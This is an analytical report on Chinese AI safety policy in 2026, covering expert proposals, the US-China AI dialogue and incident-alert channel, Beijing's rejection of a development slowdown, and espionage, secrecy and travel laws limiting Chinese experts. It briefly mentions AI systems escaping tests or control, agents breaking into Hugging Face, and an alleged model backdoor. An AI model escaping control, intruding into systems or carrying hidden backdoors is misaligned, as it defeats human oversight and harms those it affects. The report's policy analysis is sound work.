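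More research had not yet made the models easier to control. In May, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Scholars could also write about dangers that Xi has never named. For a forum at WAIC, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University produced a report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence, a word Xi did not use in his keynote. Their advisers included a specialist from a state electronics standards institute. They would have finished most of the work before Xi spoke, so his speech did not give them permission, though it made the subject easier to raise with officials afterwards.

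## Talks with Washington and Beijing's rejection of a slowdown, May to December 2026

Xi had called on Chinese officials, and then on other countries, to set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI, but he had not proposed a direct arrangement with the United States. Chinese experts did propose one, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. That month Beijing also rejected an American idea that the world's leading AI developers should slow down together.

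### The May essays and their conditions

The two governments had held no formal talks on AI risk since Geneva in May 2024. Chinese experts were calling for new talks well before Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Just before the summit, the People's Daily named "increasingly apparent" AI safety risks as a shared challenge for China and the United States.

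Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of CISS, the Tsinghua security centre that Fu founded, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University each published proposals in the week of the visit. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank close to the security services, published a fourth set.

| Author | Main proposals | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao (12 May) | Exchanges on how to test models; joint or parallel exercises; shared terms; a way to communicate about AI incidents | Narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk |
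| Sun (11 and 12 May) | More detailed risk assessment and controls for AI in nuclear systems; joint work on loss of control over agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes | Red lines that both governments accept, since a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic |
| Cai (14 May) | Exchange of incident reports and testing methods; crisis communication; early warning | Reciprocity; high-risk subjects only; a place for developing countries |
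| CICIR (13 May) | Chinese and American leadership towards an international framework for AI | Coexistence under "constructive strategic stability" |

Xiao gave the clearest reason for a channel, warning that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and blamed talk of an "AI race" for deepening mistrust and weakening incentives for safety.

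Cai set out the most explicit terms. She wanted both countries to share information, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Xi made a similar complaint about "overstretching" national security in a speech two months later, so she was not repeating him.

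CICIR, Cai and Sun disagreed about who should take part. CICIR argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and resources to bring other countries to an effective framework. Cai opposed limiting participation to a few technological powers. Sun wanted Britain, France and Russia to join the 2024 commitment on human control of nuclear weapons, and the UN to take it up. CICIR's position fits least well with the official preference for the UN, yet CICIR is the institution closest to the state. Chinese experts evidently did not have to treat the UN as the only proper forum when writing about relations with Washington.

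Some of their vocabulary came from the Party. Cai's list of incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning resembles the three systems in Xi's April 2025 remarks. But the expert report for the World Internet Conference had already extended that idea across borders in November 2025, and Trump's visit gave editors an obvious reason to print essays on AI that week. None of the proposals, as Concordia AI summarises them, would have slowed AI development in either country.

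### Four months to the first meeting

After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue, without saying what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and said their aim would be to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after four months.

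Near the end of that wait, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, made her proposal much more specific. The American magazine *Foreign Policy* published the essay on 31 August. She quoted Xi's July call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and went on to recommend that the two governments notify each other about five kinds of event:

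- major AI safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by frontier models
- serious cyber incidents involving AI
- large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure
- newly discovered vulnerabilities in AI systems

Xi had not asked governments to share any of this, but Xiao cited his keynote in support of doing so. In May, before the speech, she had already proposed communication about incidents.

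She suggested starting with designated contact points in the relevant agencies, because neither government was ready for anything more elaborate. She wrote that companies and universities had most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments had the authority to act in a crisis. She also wanted a joint technical working group to compare methods of testing models and handling incidents. She proposed that the two countries address cyberattacks by identifying infrastructure to protect and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable uses of AI.

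Her main condition was that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese government database had listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had stopped its staff from using the model.

Xiao also criticised her own government, writing that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or objectives for the dialogue and had left Americans to shape much of it. CISS posted the essay on its website with a Chinese translation, so she was also making the criticism to Chinese readers. She complained that Beijing had been too passive about a policy the two presidents had approved, which is much safer than questioning the policy itself.

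Officials stayed vague about the talks until the last moment. On 7 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to reports of coming talks by saying only that China and the US were in communication on AI, according to Shao and Feng (2026), *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* ("Foreign ministry: China and the US are in communication on AI").

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Vice Premier He Lifeng as head of the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on the American side. China's commerce ministry described it as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When a journalist asked in October about the next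 meeting and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry referred the question to "the competent department", so it was apparently not in charge of the talks.

This arrangement gave the dialogue senior leaders on both sides, but those leaders also negotiate over tariffs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Xiao and Cai had wanted specialists to compare testing methods. Such work is harder to protect from the wider dispute when the officials running the dialogue can trade it for concessions on other issues.

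Washington formally proposed the channel. Bessent said the United States had suggested that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Chinese experts had been arguing for a similar arrangement since May, and Xi's phrases about early warning and emergency response made the idea easy for Chinese officials to accept. No public evidence shows that the experts' essays led to the agreement.

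### Two texts of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published an account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
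| What the leaders did | "Established" the dialogue | Agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. The term is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the White House was not announcing talks about machines that far exceed human abilities. A Chinese scholar who used the term could still appear to be claiming that Beijing had agreed to discuss such machines.

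The two texts have the same gaps. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). TC260's 2025 scale for grading AI incidents leaves out loss of control, so it would be little help in deciding whether to report a model that had escaped from a test.

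The leaders also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Chinese experts could now offer help with the channel's working details, since both presidents had approved the channel and left those details open.

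The agreement also eased the tension between holding direct talks and working through the UN. On 28 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China valued the UN's central role and was also ready to continue exchanges with Washington through the AI dialogue. The ministry linked the dialogue to building a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". CICIR had used almost the same phrase to frame AI cooperation in May. This is weak evidence of influence, because a think tank with its connections may have known the phrase was coming. But any Chinese expert could now present a proposal on AI incidents as a contribution to the relationship the ministry had described.

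### "Fearmongering" and the "Cold War playbook"

In September, several American AI executives warned that the most advanced systems might escape human control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei asked for a global alert system and ways to verify governments' commitments, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

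China's foreign ministry had already replied on 14 September, when Guo, who would welcome the AI dialogue two weeks later, dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering". State media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, reports both phrases.

Amodei had made the proposal easy to reject. Lim (2026) notes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Amodei's essay also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Chinese officials could hardly endorse a plan from someone who wanted their cooperation but presented their political system as the opponent. In Lim's view, Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards, which Cai had also named as a condition for sharing incident reports.

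China would not have welcomed a slowdown even from a friendlier source, because it was behind the United States in frontier AI and a pause could have preserved the American lead. Lian Jye Su of the technology research group Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The demand also conflicts with the equal right to develop AI set out in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

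Different attitudes to control may also matter. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, suggests that officials in Beijing might respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. A government that trusts such methods has less reason to fear fast development. But the warnings in TC260's third framework, released the same day as Guo's reply, suggest that not all Chinese officials share this confidence.

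Lee argues that the Chinese debate is mainly about control versus speed, whereas Americans debate safety versus speed. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China worry about the Party's hold over information and social order. The economic planners and the industry ministry want faster adoption, and a State Council programme aims for uptake of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Lee concedes that the two camps overlap in practice.

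Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that weekend that fits this account. He listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, treats the essay and the foreign ministry's reply as parts of the same position. Because security officials wanted more control over AI and the economic ministries wanted more of it, a Chinese expert who favoured a slowdown would have had trouble finding a ministry to support it.

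Washington did not support a slowdown either. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. His statement sounded more cautious than Trump's but did not commit China to slower development. Because neither government favoured a slowdown, Chinese experts had no official proposal for one to support.

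### Chinese experts on slowing down

A few Chinese scientists had earlier supported some kind of halt. For example, Zeng Yi backed the 2023 pause letter, and Andrew Yao backed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Neither appeal committed them to the slowdown Amodei wanted.

In April 2026, Zeng again came close to arguing for a slowdown, in a public discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI quotes him as saying that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. Xue Lan, on the same panel, complained that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. In the remarks MIRI quotes, neither asked developers to slow down.

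The more policy-minded experts did not ask for a slowdown either. In August, two weeks before Guo's reply, Xiao argued for tests before release and responsible release practices, and wrote that competition would continue. She also wrote that Chinese developers were increasingly willing to discuss AGI, naming Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI. She said both emphasised long-term development alongside safety evaluation.

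It is hard to find a prominent Chinese expert who publicly backed the American calls after 14 September. Lee describes a small Chinese community working on frontier risk that has much less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. As examples of its work, Lee cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's system of "yellow lines" and "red lines" and the loss-of-control passages in the CAC's framework. Developers can apply such limits without agreeing to a common pace of development.

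The foreign ministry's reply probably made supporting a slowdown riskier, because Beijing had now publicly ridiculed the idea. But the leading advocates of cooperation had already left a slowdown out of their proposals in May and August, so the reply did not end an active campaign. Public sources do not show whether they left it out because they expected officials to object, thought it impractical, or disagreed with it.

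Official media still discussed human extinction after the reply. On 16 November, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, though the article did not call for slower development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post, reports that Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some people may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

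Scientists who worry about extinction can now cite *Qiushi*, which has far more authority than a standards committee, but they would still have to make the argument for a slowdown themselves. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were discussing faster ways to develop AI. According to the same blog post, Zhipu AI wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

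*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) gives a reason to think that Beijing's position could change. Chan argues that Chinese leaders now genuinely believe in the dangers of climate change, after a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety will likewise need to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. China's efforts to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, support his claim that its climate policy is about more than energy security. The parallel is imperfect because China could build a huge export industry out of clean technology, while slower AI development offers no comparable reward. But it helps explain why an American company's appeal did so badly in Beijing, and why Chinese experts had more success with proposals they could derive from Xi's own words.

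### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May, Xiao had asked for exchanges on testing. Bessent also said the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

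Beijing continued to object to American groupings. On 16 November, a journalist asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. China would accept a direct channel with the US government but not standards written by Washington and its partners, a distinction Cai had drawn six months earlier.

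Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, Xi said the two countries should increase contact and coordination, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. At the leaders' meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

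Xi's and Trump's positions were closer than this contrast implies, because Xi was asking for coordination between two governments and Trump was rejecting rules for everyone. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The agreement Bessent described would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other uses of force, although "involved" is weaker than "in control". The readout's sentence on AI does not mention military decisions, so a Chinese expert would be unwise to treat Bessent's remark as Chinese policy.

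Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' "constructive" relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan gave Chinese scholars another official document to which they could contribute ideas on AI. Michelle Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

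It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the "next round" would be in November, which treats the New York session as the first. Bessent presented the Shenzhen summit as a way to advance the dialogue, so the governments could count the leaders' discussion there as the November round. But there is no public confirmation of a separate session. On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month.

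Abiri's article in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, proposed a more ambitious agenda. He argued that an alert helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thought the main obstacle was an idea that had become policy in the United States. Chinese media could therefore print an argument for common duties on developers, at least when its writer saw the main obstacle on the American side. In October, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the official China Daily, reported on a discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington about how the talks might work.

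### The dispute over Beijing's good faith

Americans disagree about whether any of this amounts to serious cooperation. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. Shortly before the May summit, he predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He thinks Chinese leaders see safety talks as a way to obtain American technology.

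His evidence comes from past negotiations and China's incentives. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. He argues that a country that expects to catch up will not accept limits that stop it from doing so, and that nobody could verify its compliance anyway.

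MIRI's July memo uses public statements to argue the opposite, that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. It quotes Xi on loss of control, Li Qiang on a global framework and the UN ambassador Zhang Jun on preventing AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", as well as scholars such as Zeng and Xiao.

Each kind of evidence has an obvious weakness. McGuire relies heavily on one day of talks in 2024, before Xi had called for early warning systems or spoken publicly of AI escaping control. MIRI relies on public statements, which commit a government to little, and groups professors' warnings with officials' speeches. MIRI wants an international halt, but almost none of the statements it quotes supports one. Two months after the memo appeared, Beijing dismissed a proposal much milder than a halt.

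*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) draws on private conversations about loss of control that the three Americans had with researchers, officials and company representatives in Shanghai and Beijing in late April. One of the Americans presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that AI is escaping control. The three concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. However, people who agree to meet foreign visitors on this subject are more likely than most to care about it, and Graylin heard much less interest from Chinese company laboratories in July.

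The autumn's events support part of McGuire's argument. The September agreement does not restrict any Chinese model, and Beijing rejected the proposal that would have. Economic officials ran the talks while Xi was asking for looser chip controls, which fits the suspicion that China wanted technology in return. But Washington also put its Treasury secretary in charge and had proposed the channel itself, so the format is poor evidence of Chinese intentions.

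McGuire draws a comparison with 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argues that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience and so lack the sense of responsibility it created. Yet China has now accepted the AI equivalent of the hotline after only the smaller shock of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, though it has refused anything like the test ban.

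The deeper disagreement is about what would make China more willing to accept limits. McGuire recommends "maximum pressure" through export controls because he thinks Beijing would want to restrain American AI if the gap became wide enough to frighten it. Xiaomeng Lu thinks Chinese leaders took frontier risks more seriously as their own models caught up. If she is right, a wider gap would make those risks seem remote again in Beijing, and Chinese experts who want cooperation would find it harder to get officials to listen.

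McGuire and MIRI both wrote before the channel existed. How China acts when one of its own companies has a serious accident would be better evidence than the Geneva talks or a list of speeches, because an honest alert would reveal a weakness to its main rival.

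## Laws, travel limits and career risks for Chinese experts

In September 2026, Beijing and Washington agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. A Chinese scholar who gave an American colleague the same information without permission would risk an espionage investigation. The legislature revised the espionage and secrecy laws in 2023 and 2024, and Xi's speeches on AI risk did not change them. In 2026, China also tightened its rules on who may leave the country.

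### Espionage without a spy agency

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. According to the American law firm Pillsbury, it gives information related to "national security and interests" the same protection as state secrets. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the National People's Congress' official English text, extends this protection to any "document, data, material or article" on those subjects. A Chinese citizen who colludes with a foreign institution to illegally provide such material commits espionage, even if the institution has no connection to a spy agency. The institution could be a university or an AI safety institute.

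The word "illegally" limits the law, which does not forbid conversation with foreigners. But the law doesn't define what is "related to" national security, and the Third Plenum put AI safety in its chapter on national security. The clause that helped experts argue for AI supervision also makes it easier to treat their data as sensitive. For example, it would be hard to argue that a test showing a Chinese model can help an attacker shut down a power grid is unrelated to national security.

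Under the law, less serious cases can bring a warning, up to 15 days' detention or a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000). Anyone who knowingly provides a spy with premises or money, potentially including the host of a meeting, faces the same penalties. Foreign participants also risk deportation, which bars them from returning to China for ten years.

The Ministry of State Security rejected the idea that the Counter-Espionage Law endangers ordinary exchanges, saying in Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations that China's Counter-Espionage Law poses data security* (2023) that the law targets a very small number of illegal and criminal acts. That may accurately describe enforcement, but it is less reassuring to a researcher who has to decide in advance whether sending a file abroad would be one of those acts.

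### State secrets and "work secrets"

The National People's Congress' revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, has a narrower definition. A matter becomes a state secret only when authorities identify it through a legal procedure and limit who may know it. But the possible subjects are broad and include science and technology, diplomacy, major policy decisions and the Party's own secrets.

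*China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, argues that this breadth gives the government wide discretion over whom to prosecute. *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, from the newsletter Geotechnopolit, argues that foreigners exaggerate the danger. It points out that officials must now show that classification is "necessary and reasonable", and that they can mark the secret passages in a document instead of treating all of it as secret. These changes help scholars whose institutions apply them carefully, but they help little when a scholar cannot find out whether something is classified.

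NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) prints the old and new Chinese texts side by side. Several articles could affect a meeting on AI safety:

- Article 29 bans any mention of state secrets in private contacts and correspondence.
- Article 36 requires institutions to protect data that become secret only when someone combines them.
- Article 37 makes institutions follow state rules when they give secrets to foreign organisations, including those with offices in China.
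- Article 38 makes the organisers of a meeting that involves secrets take protective measures and instruct the participants.

Article 36 complicates proposals for countries to share reports of AI incidents. Each report might be harmless, but together they could reveal which Chinese systems fail and how to attack them.

The revised law also introduces "work secrets" in Article 64. These are matters that state bodies and institutions handling state secrets produce or obtain in their work. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would have "certain adverse effects". The law leaves the details to separate rules. Geotechnopolit argues that the term mainly binds government staff, who already had to keep work secrets under the 2005 Civil Servant Law. It compares the term to the American category of controlled unclassified information, but concedes that the term created a more ambiguous area.

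Scholars who advise ministries are in that area. A draft standard or the minutes of an expert committee could be a work secret, and the people who see such documents are often the ones foreigners most want to meet. The table shows the estimated risk in different kinds of conversation.

| What a Chinese expert tells foreigners | Provisions that could apply | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| General warnings about extinction or loss of control | None obvious | Low |
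| Published methods for testing models | None obvious | Low |
| Unpublished results on dangerous capabilities | Counter-Espionage Law; state secrets in science and technology | High |
| Details of an incident at a company or state laboratory | Counter-Espionage Law; combined data; possibly work secrets | High |
| What a ministry plans or how officials disagree | State secrets on policy or diplomacy; work secrets | High |

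Xiao Qian's August 2026 proposal for notices between governments mostly concerns the high-risk rows. She could publish it safely because she only described a channel and did not use one.

### Approval by employers

Chinese law makes universities and think tanks responsible for much of the control over their own staff. They must check information for secrets before publishing it. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, they must also take precautions against spying, and state security officers can summon the head of an institution that fails to correct a problem. A successful workshop with foreigners brings an institute director a little prestige, but a leak could end the director's career, so directors have a personal reason to be careful.

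Travel rules depend on a person's post. Staff in classified positions need official approval to go abroad, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe a separate system in which employers approve private trips and keep some employees' travel documents. Employers usually handle breaches of these internal rules themselves. Border officers stop a traveller only if a competent authority has issued a formal exit ban, which applies even if the employer approved the trip.

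Song and Guan explain that whether a professor counts as a "public official" for these purposes depends more on the person's actual duties than on the type of employer. A dean who manages public funds is more likely to qualify than a lecturer who only teaches. Two scientists at the same university could therefore face different procedures before attending the same conference.

Under the 2026 exit and entry regulation, anyone who writes an invitation letter for a foreign visitor is responsible for its truthfulness and must help officials verify it. A university that invites a foreign AI safety researcher must therefore be able to defend the stated purpose of the visit.

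### The travel curbs and their sources

Press reports of special limits on AI experts began in early 2025, when The Wall Street Journal wrote that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. It cited unnamed people and described the instruction as advice, not a general ban. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information or that the United States would detain executives to gain leverage over Beijing.

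In March 2026, the authorities barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving China, according to press reports cited by CISTEC, a Japanese export-control research centre. Meta was buying Manus at the time. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site summarising later Bloomberg reporting, says the price was $2 billion and that Beijing eventually forced Meta to cancel the purchase. This account is easier to check than the others because it concerns an identifiable executive and a known deal.

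Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Its sources were anonymous, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story.

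On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the curbs had grown to cover well-known start-up founders and, in some cases, executives' spouses and children, even for short trips. Two unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials had informed several specialists of the family rule. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, Bloomberg cautioned that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted expert's family. Newtalk also notes that China had long placed similar limits on managers of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics.

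The reports are consistent with one another, but those on general curbs all rely on unnamed sources. They describe an effort to keep technology and skilled staff in China, not to silence people who worry about AI. The curbs still affect discussions of safety, because engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba know how their models behave in testing, and foreign safety researchers would learn more from them than from most professors.

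### Exit bans after September 2026

The best evidence of a tougher policy is a public regulation. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials bar citizens from leaving China if those citizens break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. It sets no time limit on these bans. People who commit offences abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

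Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far this power extends. CISTEC reads the article as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export rule. Song and Guan say a ban requires a violation, and that a person's job or employer is not enough. The wording supports Song and Guan, but the Counter-Espionage Law had already created the wider power that CISTEC describes, by letting the Ministry of State Security stop any citizen from leaving if they might harm national security once abroad.

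Song and Guan nevertheless advise AI researchers to check before travelling whether what they plan to discuss is a controlled technology. They ask companies to consider whether a conversation, remote access to a computer or a file on a portable device could count as a transfer. If China adopts the export controls it proposed in October, the rules will cover more of what model developers know. A researcher could then break them by explaining too much about a restricted model at a safety workshop abroad.

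Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the scope of the new rules will become clearer only through cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Outsiders may still learn little, because although officials must normally give a banned person written reasons and explain how to appeal, they can withhold this notice when it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

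Chong also pointed to Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in Yunnan province in June. The US government said China was holding him improperly, and Beijing said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law. His case has no reported link to AI, but it gives foreign experts a reason to hesitate before attending meetings in China.

### American limits on the same people

The United States also restricts many of these exchanges. In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. The order covers student and exchange visas, so it affects long research stays much more than short conference visits. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese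 students, including those with Party connections or in critical fields.

The trade listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also makes Americans wary of technical work with its staff. Both governments are most suspicious of people who have technical knowledge and links to the Chinese state, but these are the people needed for a serious discussion of model incidents.

Chinese scientists don't have to apply for American visas when meetings are held outside the United States. The first four International Dialogues on AI Safety took place in Britain, China and Italy. Secrecy law still applies to the scientists wherever they meet.

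### Zhu Hengpeng and the limits of the record

Criticising Xi appears to have ended the career of the economist Zhu Hengpeng. He was deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state academy whose scholars also draft model AI laws and call for talks with Washington. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained him that spring after he criticised Xi's management of the economy in a private chat group. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the exact reason for his detention remains uncertain.

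If the account is right, neither a senior post nor a private setting protected him. His reported offence was criticising Xi. AI safety advocates can usually avoid doing that by presenting their proposals as ways to carry out Xi's wishes.

Warnings of human extinction do not seem to be forbidden, since Party newspapers and *Qiushi* have printed them. It would be more dangerous for an expert to argue that the leadership is causing the risk, that a named Chinese company is hiding an accident, or that the Party's control over AI is itself a threat. Experts might also hesitate to endorse a slowdown after the foreign ministry dismissed the idea in September 2026.

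Searching for AI experts who were punished would be a poor way to measure this caution. A scholar who drops a sentence from an article, declines an invitation or never applies for a trip leaves no public record, and an employer's refusal is usually private. Outsiders also can't tell whether a scholar kept quiet out of caution or because the argument seemed wrong or unhelpful.

A survey of foreign scholars of China suggests that a few sanctions can affect many people. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 of these scholars for an article published in 2020. About 9 per cent said Chinese authorities had questioned them in the previous ten years, and 5 per cent reported trouble getting a visa, yet most considered self-censorship a concern in their field. Chinese scholars have more to lose, because they cannot go home to another country when a project ends, but the survey did not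 cover them and it predates the current laws.

### Who can say what

Higher rank gives experts more freedom, but those with the best access to sensitive information can usually say the least about it. The table is an assessment based on experts' public statements and the laws above.

| Group | Most can safely do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Serving officials | Repeat and explain agreed policy | Discipline, work secrets, travel approval |
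| Staff of state institutes | Propose ways to carry out policy; publish approved test results | Review before publication; loss of access to ministries |
| Former officials | Test ideas abroad and criticise foreign governments | Lasting secrecy duties; their contacts and reputation |
| Senior university scientists | Warn of extinction and sign international appeals | Advisory posts, state funding, classified projects |
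| Company researchers | Publish papers and discuss general methods | Trade secrets, export rules, travel curbs |

Former officials are less free than they appear. Under the State Secrets Law, people who leave classified posts face limits on their jobs and foreign travel for a period, and they must keep the secrets they know even after it ends. Fu Ying, for example, can urge cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich, but she cannot reveal secrets she learned in office.

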